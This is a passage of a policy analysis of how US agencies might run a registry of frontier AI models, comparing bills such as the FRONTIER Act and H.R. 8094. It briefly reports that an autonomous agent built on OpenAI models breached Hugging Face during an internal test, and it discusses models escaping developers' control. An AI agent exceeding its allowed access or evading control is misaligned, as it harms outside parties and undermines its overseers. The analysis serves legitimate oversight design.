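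The draft would not quite create a registry. Developers would publish a report on their own websites for each frontier model they released, covering its intended use, restrictions and risk assessments. They would not have to send CAISI the model's parameter count, training compute or hardware. CAISI would receive confidential reports of safety incidents, large developers' reports on the risks of using their own models internally, and regular audits. A registry would need one more form, and the draft supplies part of it. NIST would pilot a template for documenting models that, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, would cover the model's name, developer, release date and training data cutoff.

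Private firms would do most of the checking. Any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI and give it access to records, staff and systems. CAISI could order extra audits, read the unredacted reports and revoke an auditor's licence. An auditor with that access could find out which chips ran and for how long, which would fill the hardware gap in CAISI's own testing. But the audits would not catch a developer that falsely claimed to be under the revenue threshold, because it would never hire an auditor.

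The Attorney General would bring the cases, so CAISI would not have to prosecute its own partners. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a hundred times the present maximum for ignoring a BIS survey. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that stayed in breach for a month could owe $30 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident and audit reports, which would put copies of very sensitive documents in as many as 50 more offices.

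Two of the draft's provisions would cause trouble for a host agency. The first concerns emergencies. A developer would normally have 15 days to report an incident to CAISI. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The sponsors' summary says this report would go to CAISI, but the bill text does not. CAISI's staff are the people best able to understand a model that has escaped its developer's control, but under the bill text they could hear about it two weeks after the police.

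The other is a confidentiality clause. If a company gives CAISI information under CAISI's listed duties, the clause bars any government from using that information to regulate the activity it concerns. CAISI's duties include receiving audit results and referring problems to the Attorney General. Read literally, the clause could stop the Attorney General from using the audits that CAISI had referred. The drafters presumably meant to protect voluntary testing and could fix the problem by limiting the clause to information that companies volunteer.

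CAISI would also have limited control over who files. It would send Congress recommendations on the definitions each year from 2028, but only Congress could change the threshold. The oversight provisions expire after three years unless Congress renews them. At the rate of efficiency gains that McKernon and colleagues cite, an ability that took 10^26 operations to reach at the start would take about 4 to 6 × 10^24 by then, so a developer could reach it without having to file.

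The draft would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's present allocation, and let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The draft also places CAISI in the Commerce Department without specifying that it belongs to NIST, so it leaves open whether NIST would be the host. The later FRONTIER Act goes further by taking the work away from CAISI.

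#### H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363 would put the centre inside NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers could agree to classified or unclassified tests of their models for security risks. The bill states that it gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, and it repeats the draft's bar on using companies' information to regulate them. The bar makes sense in this bill because companies would give the centre information only voluntarily. A mandatory registry added to the bill later would need exceptions to both provisions.

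One part of the bill would help a registry by requiring the centre to define, within 180 days, which AI systems matter for national or economic security, based on their characteristics and capabilities. The centre could update the definition without going back to Congress. The definition could be used to decide who files, which would bring in capable models trained with little compute. Companies might dispute it more often than a compute threshold, though, since it is easier to argue about a capability than about a number.

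The committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June 2026 but did not settle how much money the centre needs. The bill authorises $20 million a year and lets the centre hire up to 15 technical experts at special rates of pay, which is fewer than four for each of the senators' four extreme risks. The centre could hire others on ordinary government pay, but it would compete for them with the companies it tests. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million and no cap on experts, then withdrew both amendments, according to Roll Call. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

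The vote shows that members of both parties will support NIST as a tester. It is much weaker evidence that they would support NIST as a registrar, because the centre they approved would have no powers over companies. However, the bill would allow the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency, and to recommend further authority for it.

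#### The Cantwell framework

Cantwell would have NIST write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously. Developers would have to give testers access, disclose serious risks and report incidents. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a covered model.

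NIST is well suited to writing the standards. The audit before release is harder to assign, because if a failed audit can stop a release, the scheme starts to look like licensing, and someone has to decide disputed cases. If a developer disputed an auditor's finding that its model's safeguards were too weak, and NIST made the final decision, NIST could delay a product worth billions of dollars based on its own test methods. Developers would then have good reason to argue with NIST over every method it proposed, and much less reason to help improve its methods.

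## Would a new office inside the Commerce Department work?

A new office in the Commerce Department could avoid the main drawbacks of both BIS and NIST. Its engineers would not be drawn away from the registry by a backlog of chip licences. NIST could go on testing models as the companies' partner while the new office dealt with developers that failed to file. The Secretary of Commerce would oversee all three, so the office could borrow chip engineers from BIS and testers from CAISI. But it would start without staff, a budget or a secure place to keep the filings.

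Senator Romney and his colleagues proposed a new Commerce Department office, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024. Under the licensing scheme in the framework behind the bill, officials would have used the filings to help decide whether a model could go on sale. The senators introduced the bill that December, and it lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

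The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, takes a lighter approach. The sponsors developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The earlier draft gave most of the federal work to CAISI. The new bill never mentions CAISI and gives that work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

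### What developers would file

The registration clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), section 4(k), applies only to developers in the upper two of the bill's three tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model it releases; report safety incidents |
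| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Register; publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report risks from internal use of its models |
| Very large frontier developer | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary, which reports at least every six months |

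Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. The revenue and spending figures include those of a company's affiliates, and the 10^26 operations include fine-tuning and other later training.

The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but a company has to register only if it also meets the revenue test. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on training but had no revenue would not have to register. It would still have to report safety incidents to the government, but the Under Secretary might not know it existed.

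The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This limit is odd for the compute threshold, since developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. The bill even requires the Under Secretary to consider these efficiency gains when reviewing the thresholds every two years.

A company that has to register could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which would contain:

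- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its principal place of business and its US offices;
- its main owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom would answer the government's inquiries.

The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies. A private developer would have to name everyone who holds at least 5% of it or held that much at any time in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock market, the developer would have to name only owners of 50% or more. A foreign investment fund with an 8% stake would therefore appear in a private developer's filing but not in a public developer's. Securities law already requires investors to disclose stakes above 5% in public companies, which makes this difference less serious.

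Companies would renew their statements every year, or sooner if they transferred ownership of a frontier model or the information changed materially. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed, without their contact details. The bill does not specify whether the list should name the owners.

Companies would also pay fees to cover the cost of running the registry. If it needed five employees at $200,000 each, and ten companies registered, each company would pay $100,000 a year.

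The penalty for operating without a current statement, filing false information or failing to pay the fee on time is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year. A company that barely meets the spending test spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so a full year's penalty would add about 1% to that spending. The bill also lets the Attorney General seek an injunction for any breach of section 4. A judge might then order an unregistered company to stop training or selling frontier models until it filed, which would worry most companies far more than the fine.

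No company would have to register until a year after the bill became law. After that, a company would have to file within 90 days of first qualifying. A cluster at the threshold in the 2024 BIS rule could pass 10^26 operations in about a month, so a new developer could finish training its first frontier model and release it before its registration was due.

The scheme is registration rather than licensing, because the Under Secretary could not refuse or cancel a statement. Customers would not have to check the list. The bill therefore lacks the "off-switch" that Hadfield wanted registration to include, although it gives the Secretary a separate power to stop a dangerous model.

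### Where the models would appear

The House sponsors' summary describes the list as a "public registry of filed developers". This is accurate, since a disclosure statement would contain nothing about a company's models.

Before or when releasing a frontier model, any frontier developer would publish a report on its own website giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The report would also cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outsiders' role in them. It would not have to include the number of parameters, the training compute or the hardware, which McKernon and colleagues wanted the government to collect.

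A developer that redacted a model report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. If a developer released a model confidentially for security reasons, it could send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

The Under Secretary could probably build a basic model registry by collecting the reports that developers would have to publish in a machine-readable format. The Under Secretary could also make rules about the reports' form. But someone would have to find each report first, and nobody could check a training compute figure that the developer had not supplied.

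Such a registry would also miss models that companies use only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not released the model involved. The FRONTIER Act would not have required OpenAI to publish a report on that model.

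The incident would probably have counted as a "loss of control", a term the bill leaves undefined. If so, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the government to an unreleased model, but the bill does not require them to list every model in use. After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add provisions on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

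### Who would do what

The Under Secretary would receive the filings and write most of the rules, including the minimum content of safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would also license the verification organisations and review every incident report from a developer. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, and the Under Secretary could choose which of those reports to review.

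The Attorney General would take violators to court. State attorneys general could also sue if they had opted in to receive the incident reports. The Under Secretary could neither sue nor impose a fine, so the office could keep a more cooperative relationship with developers than a regulator that prosecutes them could. But it would depend on lawyers outside the office being willing to sue over a missing form.

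The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to stop a model when its development, release or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

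The Secretary would act in stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order to suspend or restrict the model. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.

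The timetable is tight. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If a developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, at most five days remain to issue the final order. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

The Secretary would therefore need a strong technical case almost from the beginning, and the Under Secretary's staff seem the obvious people to prepare it. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary, but the Secretary does not have to follow the advice.

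The bill also does not require the Under Secretary to pass on an alarming incident report from a smaller developer to the Secretary. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to hire such an organisation. A well-run department would pass on the smaller developer's report anyway, but one sentence in the bill could require it.

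The bill also doesn't set up any way to warn other developers when one company reports a dangerous capability. The Under Secretary would have to restrict the report to staff who needed to see it. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an annual summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed. A yearly summary would be too slow for an urgent warning, and with so few companies at the frontier, readers could often guess which one had the incident.

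### Would the office be strong enough?

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in an announcement from Trahan carried by Capitol Releases, though he also wanted some flaws fixed. Critics have raised several objections to the new office itself. The bill's text supports most of them, but some matter more than others for a registry.

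#### One line of definitions

The bill creates the Under Secretary in a single sentence of its definitions section. It doesn't establish an office, provide for deputies or staff, or explain how the new official would work with BIS and NIST.

A Secretary who wanted a strong office could probably assemble one by reorganising the department, but a less interested Secretary could leave the Under Secretary with a few assistants and still comply with the sentence. The post would still have a firmer legal basis than CAISI, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes as lacking formal authorisation from Congress. The administration could rename CAISI and change its remit without Congress, but only Congress could abolish an under secretary post created by statute.

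#### No Senate confirmation

The Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary. The heads of BIS and NIST are also under secretaries, but the President nominates them and the Senate votes on them. The difference may be unintentional. The earlier draft had the Secretary appoint a CAISI director, according to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and the sponsors may have kept the method of appointment when they changed the title.

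Skipping confirmation would save time, which matters because the first deadlines arrive within six months. But the Under Secretary would decide which auditors get licences and whether to raise the thresholds, which could exempt some companies. Senators could not question the candidate about ties to those companies before the appointment. The bill also sets no fixed term, so an Under Secretary who displeased the Secretary could lose the job within days.

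#### No appropriation

The bill does not authorise any spending on the office, whereas the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year. The department would therefore have no figure to cite when it asked Congress for funds. The new bill also omits special pay for technical experts.

The fees would fund only part of the office's work, because the Under Secretary could charge only enough to cover the cost of carrying out the registration clause. They could pay for the people who maintain the list, but not for those who write rules, license auditors or read incident reports. The office would probably be underfunded, with the registry its best-funded part.

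#### The 180-day deadlines

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up two systems for receiving reports and complete three sets of rules, on safety frameworks, verification organisations, and changes to models and frameworks. The rules must go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and responds to them in a final version.

BIS's experience suggests that the office would miss these deadlines. BIS published its proposed reporting rule 317 days after Biden signed the order behind it, even though it already had staff and a history of industry surveys and was writing only one rule. The new Under Secretary would have to write three, probably while still hiring staff.

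A delay would not stop the registry. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due on 28 August, but the first companies would not have to register until 1 March 2028. By then the Under Secretary would need little more than a form and a place to submit it. A delay would do more to hold up the outside assessments required of the largest developers, because that duty does not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organisation able to do them.

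#### No investigative power

This objection is the most serious for a registry, though critics sometimes overstate it. The Under Secretary could not issue subpoenas, inspect premises or take sworn testimony. But the bill provides several other ways to get information:

- The Under Secretary could require more detail in incident reports by regulation.
- The Under Secretary could see the unredacted assessment of a very large developer, along with the supporting materials, on request.
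- The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer to check earlier findings or follow up an incident.

These powers are considerable for very large developers, whose verification organisations could examine their records and systems and interview their staff. They are much weaker for the next tier, large developers, which would each hire an auditor every year. It is unclear how much of the auditor's report the Under Secretary would see, because one provision entitles the Under Secretary to a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send in full versions of anything they redact before publication.

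None of these provisions would help with a company that claimed to be outside the registry. The developer in the earlier example reports 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and leaves out its later training. BIS could demand the training logs under the Defense Production Act, but the Under Secretary could only ask for them. If the company refused, the Attorney General might have to sue on suspicion and hope to get the logs through the court's procedures for exchanging evidence.

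An employee might be the most likely source of that suspicion, and could use the confidential channel for incident reports if there had been an incident. But the bill does not protect employees from dismissal. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes the related complaint in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. Whistleblower protection and a subpoena power limited to registration would together fix most of this weakness.

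#### Uneven protection of filings

Another problem for a registry is that the bill would not exempt incident reports or the full versions of redacted model reports from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, though it would exempt assessments of very large developers.

The Under Secretary could still withhold trade secrets under the general exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. But a description of how a model escaped its controls is not obviously a trade secret, and the office might have to defend each refusal in court. State attorneys general who opted in would hold copies too. Congress could solve the federal part of the problem by extending the existing exemption to section 4.

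### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November 2026 Trahan announced a revision that would establish an Office of AI Security and released a section-by-section summary of it. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not released the bill text, so the only version with legal wording was still H.R. 9925 as introduced in July.

Establishing an office by name would answer the complaint that the bill creates an official without an office to run. The other objections depend on details the bill must still specify, above all whether the Senate confirms the head, how much money the bill authorises and whether the office can demand records. Naming the office would not make it easier to finish three rules in 180 days.

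The revision would also treat state law differently. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, while the revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. This should satisfy some critics of the July version, including ARI, which objected to overriding state safeguards. But developers might then have to file with several states as well as with the Commerce Department.

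According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Much of that work happens inside companies before a release, so the office could learn from these disclosures about models that the website reports would not cover. The office would need people who understand frontier research to read the disclosures, and the July bill provides neither the money nor the special pay to hire them.

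### Prospects in the new Congress

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce as the lead committee and also to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Subramanyam wanted the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. Saxena reports that by mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach the House floor in December.

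The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. According to the Politico report, Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

Trahan will be in a stronger position in the next Congress because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. But she may face competition from her own party. Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, audits and disclosure. He has said he would reject a federal law that prevents states from going further. Trahan's revision meets that condition, at least in outline.

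Several rival proposals would also send information to the Commerce Department or give it a leading role. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the department receive reports of AI incidents. A draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic would send it incident reports and require outside evaluators to register with it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under that draft, the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary order the halt. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bipartisan bill under which Commerce would write the rules and the National Security Agency would review the models. The department therefore has a good chance of receiving some kind of AI filing if Congress passes a frontier AI law, even one other than the FRONTIER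 Act.

Passing any such law will be difficult. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on managing the risks of frontier models, but the firm considers their scope and timing uncertain under a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. On the count in early December, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trahan therefore has a strong reason to keep Obernolte's support.

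## Could the Federal Trade Commission hold it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has the investigative powers that the FRONTIER Act would deny to the new Commerce Department official. It can order a company to answer written questions, hand over records and send its executives to testify. Congress created it in 1914 as a commission of up to five members, outside any department, to police unfair competition, and later added consumer protection. It has investigated AI developers in both areas. But frontier registries exist largely because of the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are far from the FTC's usual work.

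### Orders to report

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act comes closest to a registry power. It lets the FTC require "annual or special" reports on a company's organisation, business, conduct, practices and management (FTC, 2025), even if the FTC does not suspect the company of anything. In principle, the FTC could order every frontier developer to file a yearly report on its models without waiting for Congress. Unlike the survey power that BIS used, section 6(b) has no expiry date.

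A register built this way would be fragile. The FTC would have to send each developer an order, so a company it had never heard of would not have to report. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it asks the same questions of ten or more companies, and BIS thought in 2024 that as many as 15 might exceed its thresholds. A later commission could also lose interest. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026), the FTC also complained that its 2024 pricing study had questioned consultants instead of the businesses that set prices.

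For consumer protection investigations, the FTC instead uses civil investigative demands, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. The U.S. Code (2011) limits these demands to information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices or antitrust violations, but lets the FTC send them to anyone who may have that information. If a recipient refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

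### What the FTC has asked AI companies

In January 2024 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about three multibillion-dollar partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. It gave them 45 days to supply their agreements, explain how the partnerships affected product releases, and describe competition for the resources that generative AI needs. FTC staff published a report about a year later. The orders show that the FTC can obtain commercially sensitive material from most of the leading laboratories, though much of it would be of little use in a registry.

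The FTC's 2026 investigation is closer to a registry's subject matter. Chairman Andrew Ferguson opened it before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, which relays Reuters. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November the FTC had announced no charges against either company.

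These demands require much more detail than any registry form would. But the FTC sent the ones on safety incidents more than two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have required a report within 72 hours. An investigation also ends, so the FTC would have to start another to learn about the next generation of models.

The investigation also covers METR, a non-profit research group that both companies used to analyse incidents involving their agents. The FTC may have good reasons to want METR's records, but outside evaluators who expect the government to demand their records may become more careful about what they write down, and a registry would depend on frank evaluations.

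### When can the FTC impose a penalty?

The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company that breaks this general ban for the first time usually pays no civil penalty. The exceptions matter for a registry because the first filing a developer misses may be the one the government needs most.

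| What the company does | Civil penalty for a first violation? |
|---|---|
| Deceives consumers in a way that no specific rule or earlier order covers | No. The FTC can obtain an order, and a penalty if the company then breaks it |
| Breaks an FTC trade regulation rule that it knew or should have known about | Yes |
| Knowingly does something the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against another company | Yes |
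| Breaks a statute whose violations Congress treats as breaches of a trade regulation rule | Yes, on the same terms |
| Ignores a section 6(b) order | Yes, for each day, once the FTC has sent a notice of default and 30 days have passed |

The FTC has to sue to collect any of these penalties. The penalty for ignoring a section 6(b) order is only hundreds of dollars a day, so the threat of a court order gives companies a stronger reason to comply.

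*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) limited the FTC's power to obtain refunds, not penalties. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency go straight to court for an injunction, and for decades judges also used it to make companies repay their customers or give up their profits. The FTC had won $1.27 billion this way from a payday lending business, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The FTC can still seek refunds for breaches of its rules. In other cases, it must first win an administrative order and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

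The ruling considerably weakened the FTC's ability to fight fraud, but it would do little harm to a registry. A developer that fails to file has not usually taken money from anyone, so the government would want the filing, a penalty for the delay and perhaps an injunction. None of these depends on the power the FTC lost.

### Two bills that would send filings to the FTC

Legislators have already proposed that the FTC collect information about AI. One bill would have it keep a register of how companies use algorithms, and another would have it collect disclosures about AI models.

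#### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) would require companies to assess the effects of systems used for automated decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the current Senate version, S. 2164, in June 2025, and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a House version, H.R. 5511, that September. Companies would send the FTC a summary report before deploying a new system, then another every year. The FTC would put some of this information in a public, machine-readable repository, according to congress.wiki's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*.

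The repository would hold the wrong entries for a registry of frontier models. The Senate bill covers any computation that serves as a basis for a decision, so a large lender that scores applicants with a simple formula might have to file. A laboratory training the world's most capable model might not have to, unless someone planned to use the model for decisions the bill covers. Officials could learn a good deal about lending and hiring from the repository, but very little about who could build a cyberweapon.

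It would also arrive late, because the FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. If the bill became law in January 2027, companies might not have to file until January 2031. Neither the Senate nor the House version had left committee by late summer 2026, according to LegiScan's *US SB2164* and *US HB5511*. The latter lists only Democratic sponsors for the House bill.

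#### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

The latest version of this bill, H.R. 8094, is much closer to a frontier registry. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs, two Democrats and a Republican, introduced it on 26 March 2026. The U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would give the FTC a year to write disclosure rules, in consultation with NIST, the Commerce Secretary and the White House science office. The rules would apply 90 days later.

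A company would come under the rules if it offered the use of a general-purpose model, or services from one, and the model met any of four tests:

- it performs very well, or easily could, at tasks that pose a significant risk to security, public health, consumer protection or certain other interests;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- users download it more than 10 million times a month;
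- its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The risk test could cover a model like o1-mini, whose training compute probably fell below the usual threshold. The FTC could also raise or lower the compute figure by regulation, whereas the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could only raise it.

Developers would file information about each model with the FTC and publish some of it. The rules would have to cover training data, version and release date, intended purposes, known risks, test results and the computing power used to train and run the model. The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to report computing power. The FTC would display much of the public material in one place, in a machine-readable format. This would be a model registry, though not called one, and the public could read far more of it than McKernon and colleagues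 wanted.

The bill also solves the penalty problem, because it treats a violation as a breach of a trade regulation rule. The maximum penalty for such a breach was $53,088 in 2025, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A developer that failed to file for a year could owe about $19.4 million, compared with $3.65 million under the FRONTIER Act. Before taking action, the FTC would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that the rules covered it, which would make it hard for the company to claim ignorance.

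Two exceptions would leave serious gaps in a frontier registry. Fully open-source models are exempt, although officials may especially want to know about a capable model that anyone can download and alter. Developers could also redact whatever they needed to for cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with a brief justification, in both public documents and submissions to the FTC. The FTC might therefore receive a report on biological weapons tests with the results blacked out. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it would require developers to give the Under Secretary the full version of a redacted model report.

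H.R. 8094 was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026). That committee also leads on the FRONTIER Act, so choosing the FTC might not bring in other legislators. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that AI companies want federal transparency rules to replace differing state ones. The FTC bill might not give them that, because it doesn't override state law.

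### How well would the FTC run a registry?

The FTC is strongest at compelling disclosure and punishing violations. If the developer that reported 9.6 × 10^25 operations refused to discuss its later training, the FTC could, under H.R. 8094, demand the training logs, question the engineers under oath and ask a court to enforce both demands.

The FTC also has long experience receiving compulsory filings. Companies planning large mergers must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait before completing the deal. The two agencies have recently received roughly 2,000 such notices a year, while a registry with quarterly filings from 15 developers would receive 60. Under 2003 legislation, drug makers must also file certain agreements within 10 business days. The FTC neither approves nor rejects these agreements, so it already runs a form of registration without licensing.

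The registry could also copy the merger system to get developers to file on time. A developer would file before releasing a model, wait a set number of days, and go ahead unless the government persuaded a court to stop it. This would be milder than licensing because officials could not block a release themselves. Filing late would delay the release, which would probably motivate developers better than a fine.

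The FTC Act adequately protects ordinary business secrets in the filings. Section 6(f), as reproduced on govinfo, lets the FTC publish information in the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It also lets the FTC share confidential material with law enforcement agencies. That wording would hinder an urgent safety warning, because neither rival developers nor most public health agencies are law enforcement agencies. A registry statute would need to permit sharing with both.

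The FTC would find it harder to decide who must file and to check technical claims. It is used to thresholds based on money, such as the value of a merger, so it could easily apply the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. It has less experience counting training operations, so H.R. 8094's requirement that it consult NIST before changing the compute threshold is sensible.

Staffing is a constraint. Ferguson told House appropriators in May 2025 that the FTC had about 1,200 employees for all its work on mergers, fraud and privacy, and that he planned to shrink it to about 1,100. The FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023, but it is unclear how many technologists the agency has now. Legislators who want to give it AI work seem to think it needs more staff. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would create a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC, and a December 2025 bill from Senator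 Edward Markey would let the agency hire up to 500 people, according to congress.wiki. A frontier registry would need far fewer than 500, but they would need to be able to read a training log.

### Models without consumers

The FTC works across the whole economy, and its supporters can fairly say that this suits a general-purpose technology. It has investigated data breaches, deceptive advertising and chatbots used by children, so it will recognise many of the ways a model can hurt the public. It is also the natural agency to pursue a developer that advertises safeguards it doesn't have.

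The FTC's broad authority is less useful when a model has no customers. If a laboratory keeps its best model to itself and uses it to help build the next one, there may be no consumer to deceive, because the laboratory has not sold the model and may not have made any promises about it. The FTC could argue that careless containment is unfair because it is likely to injure people outside the company, but it would have to connect the risk to consumers, possibly before anything had gone wrong. H.R. 8094 would not help, since it applies to models that a company provides to others.

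Congress could avoid this argument by writing a registry statute that covered internal models. Changing how the FTC's staff see the companies would be harder. The staff build cases, and a developer's lawyers would expect them to search each filing for evidence to use in the next case. Infobae reports that Anthropic has already told investors the present investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. NIST would risk losing developers' voluntary help if it could impose fines, and the FTC could therefore expect even less of that help.

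Another difficulty is that the FTC would need specialists in model behaviour to determine what caused an incident. Ferguson told Reuters in September that the companies' logs from the recent incidents showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That distinction may matter little in consumer protection law, because the company can be responsible either way. It matters much more for a registry, because a badly worded instruction and a model that evades control call for different warnings to other developers.

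Ferguson also co-chairs a White House working group that has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. His position there could bring reports to the FTC's attention sooner. But it also gives the head of a formally independent commission a White House role, which adds to the concerns raised by the Supreme Court's ruling on when a President may dismiss such officials.

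The FTC would struggle most with the most sensitive filings. H.R. 8094 would have developers describe how their models respond to questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but the FTC has little experience with weapons or classified material. It would need specialists with security clearances, and a secure place for them to work, to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. Without them, it makes some sense to let developers redact the dangerous passages, but then no one in government would be guaranteed to see the full report.

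## Could the Energy Department hold it?

The Energy Department already has the cleared weapons scientists and secure workplaces that the FTC lacks. One of its main jobs is maintaining the country's nuclear weapons, through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The department also owns 17 national laboratories. They employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the Department of Energy AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill.

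Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to NNSA. The department's supercomputers, such as El Capitan and Venado, can simulate nuclear reactions and the effects of weapons. A registry could use both the laboratories' staff and these computers. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, which is often secret.

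### What the department has tested

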